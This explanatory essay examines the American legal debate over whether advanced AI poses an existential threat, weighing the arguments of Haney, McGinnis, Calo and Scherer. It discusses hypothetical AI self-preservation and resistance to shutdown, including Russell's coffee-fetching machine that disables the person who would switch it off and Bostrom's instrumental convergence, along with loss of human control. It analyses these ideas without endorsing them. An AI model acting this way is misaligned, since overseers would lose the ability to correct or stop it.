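# The divide in American legal scholarship over whether advanced AI is a serious threat

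## Where does the claim that American legal scholars are divided over AI danger come from?

American legal scholars disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and how the law should respond. The idea that they form two opposing groups comes from Brian Haney's *The Perils and Promises of Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), which divides legal scholarship on the threat of AI into "two distinct camps". One camp recognises the threats that malicious and reckless use of AI could pose. The other dismisses an AI apocalypse as science fiction. Haney criticised both because he thought neither treated the existential threat with the urgency needed to prevent a disaster.

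Haney had graduated from Notre Dame's law school in 2018 and ran a company called Martian Technologies. His article came out in Notre Dame's *Journal of Legislation*. Lawyers cite it as a 2018 work, and Haney posted a version online that October. But the journal's cover page is dated June 7, 2019, and some of the notes cite websites visited that May.

Haney names two scholars in the science-fiction camp. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010), an essay for the online companion to the *Northwestern University Law Review*, that fears of uncontrollable machines are "overblown". Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington School of Law, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), a symposium paper for the *UC Davis Law Review*, that he saw no existential threat from AI in the foreseeable future. Haney places Matthew Scherer, a practising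 attorney, on the other side. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, proposed a federal agency to certify AI systems as safe. Haney credits Scherer with steps "in the right direction" but says they stop short of the most advanced systems.

Haney attacks what can be called the dismissive view, that AI poses no existential threat worth much legal attention in the foreseeable future. The concerned view is that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that law should act on the possibility. Haney's wording shifts a little by his conclusion, where he describes the camps as the two ends of a "spectrum of possibility". The science-fiction position is at one end, and the belief that AI will soon change human life for ever is at the other.

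### Law reviews and what their authors write

All four works appeared in law reviews or similar law-school journals, which, unlike the journals of most other disciplines, are usually run by students. The legal news site Above the Law remarked somewhat mockingly in *Are Law School Journals Really Better Than Peer-Reviewed Academic Journals?* (2019) that law professors must earn their credentials from a collection of second- and third-year students. Authors mostly submit through a shared online platform, and the student editors choose which submissions to accept. At Washington University, a committee of seven articles editors first picks the manuscripts, of about 25,000 words each, that it thinks a larger group should read, the editor-in-chief explains in WashU's *Leading the Law Review*. The American University Law Review receives about 2,500 submissions a year and publishes six issues.

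Some journals do seek outside advice. At one University of Alabama School of Law journal, editors read manuscripts blind, the articles committee votes on them, and the journal then typically arranges an informal peer review before the managing board decides. But the usual procedure doesn't require a computer scientist to read a lawyer's article about computers. Calo tells his readers that he is a law professor with no formal training in AI. Publication alone is therefore weak evidence for the technical claims in this literature, which need checking against other sources of evidence.

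Legal scholars also tend to offer proposals along with their analysis. They write partly for the legislatures, agencies and courts that can change the law, so readers expect an author who finds a gap in the law to suggest how to fill it. Scherer outlines a statute, McGinnis recommends federal research grants, and Haney sets out three problems that any regulator of advanced AI would have to solve. Calo is the most reserved of the four and calls his essay "a roadmap, not the road itself", though he too advises policymakers on where to direct their attention. An argument over how dangerous AI is therefore quickly becomes an argument over what government should do and what it should do first.

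### Before the harm or after it

Lawyers sort the tools for controlling dangerous activities by when they apply. Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, through licensing, testing or certification. Ex post regulation imposes legal consequences after harm has happened, chiefly through lawsuits for damages. Most of those suits fall under tort law, which lets people sue for injuries that others cause them.

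Suppose a bottle of soda explodes in a customer's hand. A rule requiring bottlers to pressure-test their glass before selling it works ex ante. The customer's lawsuit works ex post, and what she must prove depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, she must show that the bottler failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping an inspection. Under strict liability, she need only show that the bottle left the plant with a defect and that the defect injured her, even if the bottler took reasonable care.

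With soda, the two approaches can work side by side, and society can tolerate the occasional burst bottle and learn from it. The second approach works less well for catastrophes, since a lawsuit requires a surviving plaintiff, a working court and a defendant able to pay. Scherer argues that the autonomy of AI systems makes their actions hard to foresee and control, which might make ex post regulation ineffective, particularly where a system poses a catastrophic risk. He also considers ex ante regulation difficult, because people can develop AI with little visible infrastructure and from many places at once.

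### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of tasks that human intelligence can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess or sorting documents for a lawsuit. Legal scholars draw the line between the two in different places. Haney, following the physicist Max Tegmark, defines AGI as AI capable of accomplishing any goal. McGinnis prefers the term "strong AI" for machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. Calo sets a much lower bar in a footnote, applying the term AGI to any system that can work in several domains, even if it cannot do some kinds of mental work. A single program that translates French, writes computer code and plays chess would meet Calo's definition but fall far short of Haney's. More recently, Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human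 Safety* (2026) defines AGI by its behavior, as human-level AI that independently pursues high-level goals by making and carrying out long-term plans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Haney adopts, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. It need not have a body or feelings, or resemble a person in any other way.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The damage must be permanent, and Bostrom (2009) writes of events that would "completely and irreversibly" destroy that future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity survives it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential if civilisation recovered.

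Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what its makers or the public want. Scherer borrows an example from a standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which programmers give a system the goal of minimising human suffering. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the system's optimal decision is to end the human race as soon as possible. The system has no malice and may even have an accurate model of what the programmers meant, but it is programmed to pursue the goal they wrote down. Scholars disagree about how often such mismatches would arise. Salib and Goldstein expect AGI systems to be misaligned by default, whereas McGinnis thought that programmers could fix a machine's indifference to human welfare fairly easily.

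### The public debate behind the articles

Legal scholars took these ideas from other fields. The oldest is the "intelligence explosion", which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument depends on each generation of machines being able to improve substantially on the last, which Good assumed but did not demonstrate.

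Haney quotes Good's best-known line, which calls such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but leaves out the condition that ends the sentence. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the whole sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge thought Good had not followed this worry far enough, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which has given sceptics reason to distrust predicted dates in this field.

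Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the subject a much wider audience. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes the book as exploring the future of AI and related technologies and the risks they may pose to human civilisation. Bostrom's central worry is that a system far more capable than people could pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, and that people might be unable to stop it. Calo, who disagrees with the book, calls it the most common citation for the belief that AI is civilisation's greatest threat. He acknowledges that Bostrom does not present a malignant superintelligence as inevitable, only as a danger acute enough to deserve serious thought.

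The entrepreneur Elon Musk did more than any philosopher to bring the question to lawyers' attention. At an MIT symposium in October 2014, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps at both national and international level. Scherer quotes these remarks near the start of his article, struck that they came from the head of a technology company, since such people do not usually ask for regulation. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had voiced similar concerns. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the biggest risk "we face as a civilization", a remark Haney quotes in his opening paragraph. Musk's warnings show that the fear had spread to people who pay for AI research, but they are weak evidence that the fear is correct.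 Calo objects that Musk, Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking had no work experience in the field.

### Legal writing before the two camps

The American jurist Richard Posner raised the danger of machines before any of the four authors did, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He was chief judge of his federal appeals court from 1993 to 2000, according to the University of Chicago Law School. In a footnote, Scherer quotes the book's warning that without careful programming, robots "might prove indiscriminately destructive and turn on their creators."

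The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, collected more of the book's remarks in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*. Posner thought robots might reach and then exceed human intelligence within decades. He suggested people might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", with robots caring as little for humans as humans do for other primates. He added that a robot did not have to be conscious to be destructive. In another passage, quoted in a hostile Mises Daily review, he imagined superintelligent robots that might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us".

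Posner's reasons differed somewhat from Bostrom's. As MIRI points out, Posner worried about machines that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species". Bostrom was concerned that a powerful system could be dangerous without rebelling, because almost any final goal would give it reason to use all the resources it could get, including those that keep people alive.

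It is easy to overstate how far Posner's book anticipated the concerned view. MIRI describes him as discussing the risks of AGI "at some length", but the environmental-law scholar Edward Parson, in his review *The Big One* (2007), reports that the book concentrates on asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator accident, global climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson, Posner quickly set aside superintelligent machines and self-replicating nanomachines because it would take decades of scientific advance to make them real threats. The two accounts are compatible, since an author can describe a danger vividly and still rank it below others. Bostrom reports that Posner rated existential risk "significant", but that judgement covers threats to human survival in general, not AI specifically.

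The book did not start a legal literature on the subject either. In 2010 McGinnis remarked in a footnote that AI "has not bulked large in legal scholarship", and the one article he mentioned, by Lawrence Solum in 1992, was about whether an AI could serve as a trustee. In 2016 Scherer wrote that the prospect of regulating AI had met with "radio silence" from the "normally voluble world of legal scholarship", except in the law of robotics, where Calo and others had already published. He was not entirely surprised, because licensing, research oversight and tort liability all seemed badly suited to intelligent and autonomous machines. He cited McGinnis's essay for the point that AI research requires little money. McGinnis had concluded from this that a ban on dangerous AI research would be nearly impossible to enforce.

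## Why did John McGinnis and Ryan Calo think fears of an AI catastrophe were misplaced?

McGinnis and Calo both advised lawmakers against building AI policy around the fear of human extinction, but they held nearly opposite views of the technology. McGinnis expected machines with general human abilities and thought people could make them safe, while Calo saw no sign that anyone knew how to build such a machine. A good answer to one can therefore leave the other's argument unanswered, which matters because Haney groups them together.

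McGinnis first answered the suspicion that strong AI is fantasy by observing that travel to the moon was also a staple of science fiction until a single government programme achieved it. His argument depended on three claims. The first, which philosophers call functionalism, is that thinking doesn't depend on the material that does it, so a computer could in principle reason as well as a brain. The other two are that computers will become powerful enough and that programmers will write software that uses the power. He expected computers to match the brain's raw capacity between 2025 and 2030, based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He was less definite about software. He pointed to programs that beat the best chess players and cars that drove themselves through city traffic, and concluded only that machines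 surpassing human intelligence were "quite plausible".

### Human nature and machine motives

McGinnis wrote that two fears might push governments to regulate AI. One is that machines will escape human control, and the other is the destruction that computer-driven weapons could cause. His main example of the first fear is Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who warned in a widely discussed 2000 magazine article that people could not ultimately control such machines. McGinnis thought Joy's pessimism was more powerful because Joy accepted that AI might bring great benefits.

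McGinnis argued that human beings put their own welfare, and that of their relatives, ahead of other creatures' because animals that did so were more likely to pass on their genes. AI will not come directly from biological evolution, or necessarily from anything like it, so he saw no reason to assume that a machine would share the human tendency to evade constraints and take power. He called the confusion of human capabilities with human nature "the single greatest systemic mistake" in thinking about machine intelligence, and he blamed science fiction for perpetuating it.

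McGinnis allowed that AI might be dangerous if researchers created it through a kind of tournament, in which each version advances by defeating others. A will to power might also emerge unplanned from some line of research. He thought the greatest problem was that a machine without such a will could still be indifferent to people and solve problems in ways that hurt them. But he considered indifference "much more easily cured" than innate malevolence, because programmers could make a machine weigh human values in its decisions.

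Haney replies that the argument from anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that are not human, "cuts both ways". He takes the point from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People place the village idiot and Albert Einstein at opposite ends of the range of intelligence, but the two are close together on a wider scale. A machine that reaches the village idiot's level may therefore pass Einstein soon afterwards, surprising observers who have been judging it by human standards.

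This is a reasonable warning about timing, but it doesn't answer McGinnis, who was writing about what a machine would want and had already accepted that strong AI would soon overtake human abilities. Everything Haney says about Einstein could be true, and a superintelligence could still have no urge to rule. Haney also says McGinnis supposed that a lack of willpower should remove the fear, but leaves out what McGinnis wrote about indifference.

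A much stronger reply starts from McGinnis's own premise. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also warns against seeing human drives in machines. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently didn't consider why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. Bostrom adds that an AI's motives could be even less human than the insect's, because the insect evolved and would probably care about food, injury and offspring.

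From there Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion, using what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such goal is self-preservation, because an agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it is still around to help, even if it places no value on its own survival. An agent has similar reasons to stop others from changing its goals and to gather resources. Bostrom suggests that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources after making them, so that it could keep rechecking the count. But he adds that it would keep checking only if this didn't require giving up something it valued more, and that an agent facing rivals of similar strength might not find expansion worthwhile.

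Bostrom's reply refutes one step in McGinnis's reasoning, because a machine without an evolved will to power could still seek power as a means to something else. But McGinnis can answer that the cure is to program the machine to care about people, and then the dispute is over how hard that would be. Scherer expected it to be quite hard, partly because human values are "nearly impossible to define with any precision". McGinnis comes close to conceding this when he discusses government funding and admits that officials have no sufficiently clear definition of a finished friendly AI. Indifference may well be easier to cure than malevolence, but both could be very difficult to cure.

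His denial that strong AI will "necessarily" reflect human malevolence is also a rather weak reply to people who fear catastrophe, since they need only think that a dangerous machine is reasonably likely.

### Robots in war

McGinnis took the military fear to be that malevolent people would use ever more capable machines to do ever more damage. The United States had gone from ten unmanned Predator aircraft in use in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007, and he thought robots might do most of the fighting in wars twenty or twenty-five years later. He argued that wars would happen with or without AI, so robots should be compared with the human soldiers they replaced.

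McGinnis expected replacing soldiers with robots to help in several ways. Chemical and biological weapons are less effective against robots than against people. Armies often use lethal force to protect their own soldiers, so a commander with only machines at risk could more readily use nonlethal weapons such as stun guns. Robotic weapons also favour technologically advanced countries, especially the United States, which he regarded as, on the whole, the best enforcer of peaceful conduct. He also saw no obstacle in the law of war. The ban on deliberately harming civilians would apply to robots as it does to other weapons, and the rule of proportionality might become stricter, because an army has less need to protect a robot from injury than a person.

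Haney quotes McGinnis on the battlefield fear without answering these points, but he reports elsewhere in his article that terrorist organisations were already using AI in drones to deliver explosives. This counts against one of the points, because it means the technology does not favour only advanced states. McGinnis's comparison between robots and soldiers also assumes that the same wars take place either way. He doesn't consider that a government might go to war more often if it risked none of its own soldiers. Total harm could then rise even if his claims about restraint in battle are correct.

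### The case against a ban

Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up the technologies that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis replied that this would require legal prohibitions, which would fail. If the United States acted alone, it would give hostile states more reason to develop AI and would weaken the country that, in his view, did most to keep the world at peace. A global agreement would fail too, he argued. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it was to talk states out of nuclear weapons, and AI would be even harder to police. A bomb requires large facilities and depends on relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to strong AI and a researcher can work on it "in a garage". Even a domestic ban would be difficult to enforce, because the inventions are worth so much money.

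Joy had also suggested that scientists swear something like a Hippocratic oath not to work on AI that could displace the human race. McGinnis expected many of them to refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast. He thought governments would not let their own scientists keep such an oath, and private industry would pay scientists well to break it. Even those who wanted to keep it would have trouble, since nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI.

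McGinnis's strongest argument is the one about rivalry between states, and Haney himself makes much the same point when he warns that American oversight could let China and Russia reach AGI first. The claim that AI could be built in a garage is weaker. Scherer thought McGinnis had, if anything, overstated the resources needed, since anyone with a modern computer and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. But building the most powerful systems takes far more than contributing code to a project. Calo wrote in 2017 that as few as seven companies seemed to have AI capabilities that "vastly outstrip all other institutions", and he credited the recent successes to faster computers and much more data. If the most capable systems come from a handful of large firms, regulators can identify who is building them.

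McGinnis's argument also supports a narrower conclusion than he claims. He says that regulating AI research is impossible without "empowering the worst nations on earth", but nearly all his evidence concerns outright prohibition, which fails if one determined group escapes it. A rule that companies must test certain systems before selling them can still prevent harm even if some companies evade it. He moves from bans to "heavy regulation" without examining anything in between.

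### Paying for friendly AI

McGinnis proposed that the American government fund research into "friendly AI" rather than impose a ban. He took the term from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, and defined it as AI that will not use its autonomy to become a danger to mankind. He wanted a grant programme like that of the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. He preferred grants to detailed rules because officials did not know enough to write them, and he doubted that a prize would work without a clear definition of success.

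McGinnis had another reason for wanting this research to go faster. New technologies such as nanotechnology and biotechnology could cause disasters that nobody anticipates, just as few people foresaw that early industrial machines might warm the climate. An AI able to analyse huge amounts of data could act as "a fire alarm" for such dangers. It could also show that some feared technologies were harmless, so that governments would not suppress them.

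McGinnis did not think AI would become friendly by itself. The Singularity Institute seemed to him to want government to stay out. He disagreed because he could not rule out less friendly kinds of AI and wanted public money to give the friendly kind a lead. Haney's choice of McGinnis to represent the science-fiction camp is odd given this position.

McGinnis thought friendly AI could help people find defences against the dangerous kind if it had a head start in computing power, though he admitted that success was not guaranteed. His own case against bans suggests this lead would be hard to keep. If strong AI can be reached by many routes, at little cost and for large commercial rewards, a modest grant programme in one country has no obvious way to keep friendly AI ahead. Grants also affect only the researchers who apply for them.

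### No known path to general intelligence

Calo discusses AI catastrophe in the last part of his essay, after a long survey of other policy questions. He accepts that if the danger were real, discussing anything else would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. He reports objections from "prominent voices in artificial intelligence" who, he says, have convincingly challenged Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but he doesn't claim to refute the danger himself.

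The main objection is that nobody can point to a path from existing techniques to a machine that rivals people in every domain. A machine built for chess can beat any human at it, but Calo wrote that nothing in the research on machine learning or search showed how to model even a lower mammal's intelligence in full. The Australian computer scientist Mary-Anne Williams had told him that after some sixty years of work, robots were "about as smart as insects". In his history of the field, early researchers hoped to build one reasoning machine that could do everything, and when that failed they turned to separate problems such as chess or converting speech to text. Nearly every technique behind the breakthroughs of the 2010s was decades old.

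Haney calls the claim "patently misguided" and cites reinforcement learning as proof. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the program's possible situations, the actions available in each, their likely results and the rewards. Haney says these methods "quite literally model" human decision-making, rational agency and intelligence.

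Haney's argument fails because a Markov decision process is only a way of writing down a decision problem. It can describe a robot vacuum cleaner crossing a carpet as well as a broker trading shares. Writing a problem in this form doesn't show that any program can solve it, let alone that one program can solve all such problems. Calo had also named reinforcement learning among the techniques that offered no path, so Haney needed to say what Calo had overlooked about it. Haney's point about the exponential growth of data and computing power is better. That growth doesn't identify a path either, but it is a reason to expect one sooner.

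Calo's argument also has a gap. Researchers saw no path to general intelligence in 2017, but that shows how little they knew, which makes it hard to infer how far away general intelligence was. Rapid progress might reveal a path within a few years. His phrase "the foreseeable future" was in effect a forecast, and AI systems have since become much more general than it led readers to expect.

### Who gives the warnings

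Calo adds that the warnings come "almost exclusively" from people who have never worked in the field, a point he takes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. It is fair to ask whether a physicist or an entrepreneur understands the technology, but their argument about what a capable machine would do can still be sound. Calo's own evidence weakens the generalisation. In a footnote he names Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, as one of a handful of AI experts who share the worry. He also says he has been to several events where established computer scientists put forward some version of the doomsday scenario. Haney answers with the broader claim that many AI researchers expect machines eventually to exceed human performance at every task, but a researcher could believe this without expecting a disaster.

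Calo makes fun of Bostrom in another footnote. He reads a 2003 paper by Bostrom as arguing that people are probably living in a computer simulation created by their distant descendants. If AI kills everyone, there will be no descendants to create it, so Calo deduces that Bostrom must be "wrong about something". But in the paper Bostrom argues only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at humanity's stage die out before they can run such simulations, the survivors run hardly any, or people are almost certainly living in one. His argument therefore allows for extinction. The joke also works only if Bostrom predicted extinction by AI, and as Calo says on the same page, Bostrom only called it a serious danger.

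### Whether a machine would want to dominate

Calo also argues that even if someone built a superintelligence, there would be no reason to think it would be "bent on world domination" unless somebody had programmed it that way. He cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was leading AI research at Facebook at the time, as saying that computers do not have testosterone. This argument is similar to McGinnis's argument about evolution, and Bostrom's reply to McGinnis applies here too.

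Russell made that reply to LeCun in an online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He describes a very simple Markov decision process in which a machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby will switch the machine off with probability *p*, but the machine has a button that switches off the person. Russell assumes that nothing else can go wrong and that pressing the button carries no penalty. The machine gets the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button first, so for any *p* above zero, the best plan includes pressing the button. Russell stresses that the machine feels no hatred and has no desire for power or built-in instinct to survive.

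The example refutes the claim that a machine would need a programmed desire to dominate before it acted against people, but it doesn't show how likely such behavior is in practice. The only goal of Russell's machine is to get coffee. An engineer could add a penalty for harming people, but would then have to think of every other harmful shortcut as well, or find a way to make avoiding harm in general one of the machine's goals.

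### Malice and misuse

Calo then distinguishes three ways AI might end humanity. It might turn on people out of malice, destroy them by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal, or serve as a weapon for a person or group that wants to end human life.

Calo dismisses the idea of a machine that wakes up and decides to kill everyone. He says it belongs to Hollywood and has "next to no support in the computer science literature". He also reports that the mainstream AI community thought itself hundreds of years from knowing how to build a machine that could form an intent to harm. His better-known opponents would mostly agree that malice is the wrong thing to worry about. Scherer says explicitly that the risk he describes does not stem from malevolence, and Bostrom's and Russell's arguments do not depend on it either.

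Deliberate misuse troubles Calo more. He imagines someone using AI to compromise nuclear security, destabilise markets through trading algorithms, or incite violence with false messages aimed at particular people. Still, he finds the path from such acts to the end of humanity "narrow, and for now the stuff of graphic novels". Haney misquotes Calo as calling AGI itself the "stuff of graphic novels", when Calo was describing the step from human misuse to extinction.

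Calo's actual claim is easier to defend, because ending the human race is far harder than causing terrible damage. The claim covers only extinction. A breach of nuclear security could kill millions of people without ending humanity, and Calo does not suggest in this passage that such events are unlikely.

### The paperclip argument

Calo gives the most careful treatment to the possibility that an AI causes a catastrophe by accident. In Bostrom's best-known example, an extremely powerful AI told to make paperclips destroys the Earth while mining for materials. Calo sees some appeal in the idea, since computers do what people tell them to do and not what people want. He compares it to the story of King Midas and to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which enchanted brooms carry water until they nearly drown Mickey Mouse. But he objects that the machine would have to be "so primitive as to perceive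 a singular goal", one that some person has arbitrarily assigned to it, and yet so advanced that it can outwit and overpower all of humanity. He thinks this combination is about as unlikely as a malicious AI.

The standard reply is that a machine with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. That skill can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island or calculating the digits of pi for ever. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

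On this view, Calo confuses the simplicity of a system's goal with the system's ability. The word "primitive" describes only the goal, which a system can pursue with extremely sophisticated planning. A chess program, his own example, pursues a single aim that a person chose for it, yet no human can beat it. This shows that a system with a narrow goal can still be highly capable. It doesn't prove that a paperclip maker could defeat humanity, because the world, unlike chess, is not a closed game.

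Calo also writes as if the machine could not perceive anything beyond its one goal. But Bostrom had written in his book that an AI "could know exactly what we meant and yet be indifferent" to it, and Scherer had quoted that line a year before Calo wrote. The paperclip maker may understand that its owners wanted a normal supply of paperclips, but it has no motive to care.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes would, but would rarely change it, even if the goal seemed silly to us. A machine built to make paperclips would judge any change by that goal, and giving it up would usually mean fewer paperclips. He describes an exception in which a second machine, able to read the paperclip maker's code, offers to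 build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker will join it in preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker might then accept a new goal, but only because the bargain serves its original one.

Calo would get more help from writers who reject Bostrom's definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. A machine that never questioned its goal of making paperclips would then fall short of full intelligence, as Calo's objection implies. But changing the definition does not make the machine any safer, since it might still plan well enough to overpower people. Bostrom anticipated this point and wrote that a system might fail to meet some richer standard of rationality and still be very powerful.

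*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic". It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so an organism's intelligence is tied to its values from the start. This is plausible for animals but much less certain for machines that engineers build and train. McGinnis relied on that difference when he argued that AI need not inherit the drives of evolved creatures. Even if intelligence always came with values, those values might not include concern for human beings.

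Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can also overstate it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak version, that almost any such pair can go together in some environment. The paper offers counterexamples to the strong version, in which a machine's environment gives it reason to change its own goals, but these do not refute the weak version. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

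Calo said only that a brilliant machine with a trivial goal was unlikely, so the reply has limited force against him. It shows that such a machine involves no contradiction and that the oddness of the combination is no evidence against it, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) concedes this about the paperclip maker, although its larger argument is that the ordinary training of language models could also produce dangerous goals. Estimating the probability would require knowing how engineers actually give goals to their systems and how often those goals go wrong. On this question, Bostrom says only that simple goals are probably easier to build in than humane ones, in his 2012 paper, and Calo offers only his sense that the combination is odd.

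### The cost of paying attention

Calo considers his strongest argument to be that attention and research money are limited, so whatever policymakers devote to a remote apocalypse is unavailable for addressing harms that AI is already causing. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world, not that they will become too smart and take it over. Calo feared that a fixation on extinction would bring what the information scientist Solon Barocas called an "AI Policy Winter", a term modeled on the period in the late 1980s when money for AI research dried up.

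The rest of Calo's essay describes the problems he thought were being neglected. Courts were using secret algorithms to help sentence criminal defendants, and Wisconsin's highest court had held that a defendant could challenge the resulting score but not the algorithm. He also discusses safety standards for machines such as driverless cars, the use of force, privacy and the loss of jobs. There was little official attention to divide among these issues, because government had only just begun to take an interest in AI. Calo found no congressional hearings on it before 2016.

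Haney rejects the contrast between immediate and distant harms, and insists that the existential threat from AGI is itself "an immediate harm". That claim depends on his evidence that AGI is near, but it still exposes a weakness in Calo's argument. Calo objects to "disproportionate" attention, and judging what is disproportionate requires some estimate of the danger. If the earlier arguments about paths and motives are weaker than he believed, the danger deserves a larger share of attention. Calo also assumes that concern about extinction draws attention away from other problems, when it might instead make people more interested in AI generally. Calo gave no measurements in 2017, and he returned to the subject in 2023.

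Calo wrote that any risk to humanity makes some debate worthwhile, and that if there is "even a remote chance" of an AI apocalypse, "perhaps we should pay some attention to the issue." He described this as a problem of low probability and high loss. Even a low probability can mean a large expected loss when so many lives are at risk. A one in ten thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Nobody could have justified that particular probability in 2017, and a lawmaker might reasonably distrust any calculation based on an invented number. But a sceptic who wants the danger to receive almost no attention has to argue that the chance is far smaller than one in ten thousand, and Calo's arguments do not establish that.

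## How did Matthew Scherer propose to keep AI systems under legal control?

Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe, and a rule that would make it easier to make companies pay for harm from uncertified systems. He wanted a law worth having whether or not the forecasts of catastrophe came true. His article, first posted online in May 2015, treats AI as a "public risk", a term the legal writer Peter Huber coined for mass-produced, widely distributed dangers that lie largely outside the understanding and control of the people exposed to them. Early writers on public risk had nuclear technology and environmental threats in mind, and Scherer expected AI to be harder to regulate than either.

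Scherer first had to define AI. Many computer scientists define it by the pursuit of goals, but Scherer objected that lawyers would then have to define "goal", and that even a simple stamping machine arguably has one. He settled for what he called a "blissfully circular" definition, in which AI means machines that can do tasks that people would say require intelligence if a human did them. He left it to his proposed agency to find a better definition.

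### Why AI is hard to regulate

Scherer illustrates the problem of unforeseeable behavior with C-Path, a machine-learning program that analysed breast cancer tissue. Pathologists suspected that studying the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, along with the cancer cells might help them predict how a patient would fare. In a large study, C-Path's results showed that the stroma was a better guide than the cancer cells, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Chess programs likewise make moves that break the rules of thumb human players learn. A computer sometimes produces answers that even its programmers did not expect, because it can search far more possibilities than a person can, without a person's preconceptions. Scherer thinks it is a mistake to call this creativity.

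The unpredictability of learning systems matters in court because tort law generally makes people pay only for harm they could have foreseen. A court can also excuse a careless defendant if a later event, known as a superseding cause, contributed enough to the harm. Suppose a delivery robot picks up a dangerous habit from the traffic in one city, months after it left the factory. The manufacturer could argue that this experience caused the accident, and if the court agreed, an injured pedestrian might get nothing. Scherer finds this result awkward because designers build learning systems to find solutions nobody planned, so they intend the unpredictability even though they don't intend the particular accident.

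C-Path is a mild example, since it surprised doctors with a finding they could check and took no action on its own. Scherer admits that the surprises had been limited so far, and that a chess program making a strange move is still only playing chess. The legal obstacle may also be smaller than he suggests. He quotes the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, who points out that some kind of injury is foreseeable whenever anyone introduces a new technology, even if how and when it will happen is not. A court that asked only whether the robot's maker could foresee some traffic accident would let the pedestrian's case go ahead.

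Autonomous systems are also hard to control. People can lose control of a machine through a corrupted file, a security breach, the speed of computers or flawed programming. Flawed programming interests Scherer most, because the loss of control may then result from a deliberate choice. People may struggle to regain control of a system that can learn and adapt.

Scherer distinguished between a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and a loss of general control, when nobody can. If a shipping company cannot stop its own autonomous vessel but the coastguard can, the company has lost only local control. Scherer thought even a loss of general control would not necessarily endanger the public as long as the system's objectives matched the public's, but he expected that match to be difficult to achieve.

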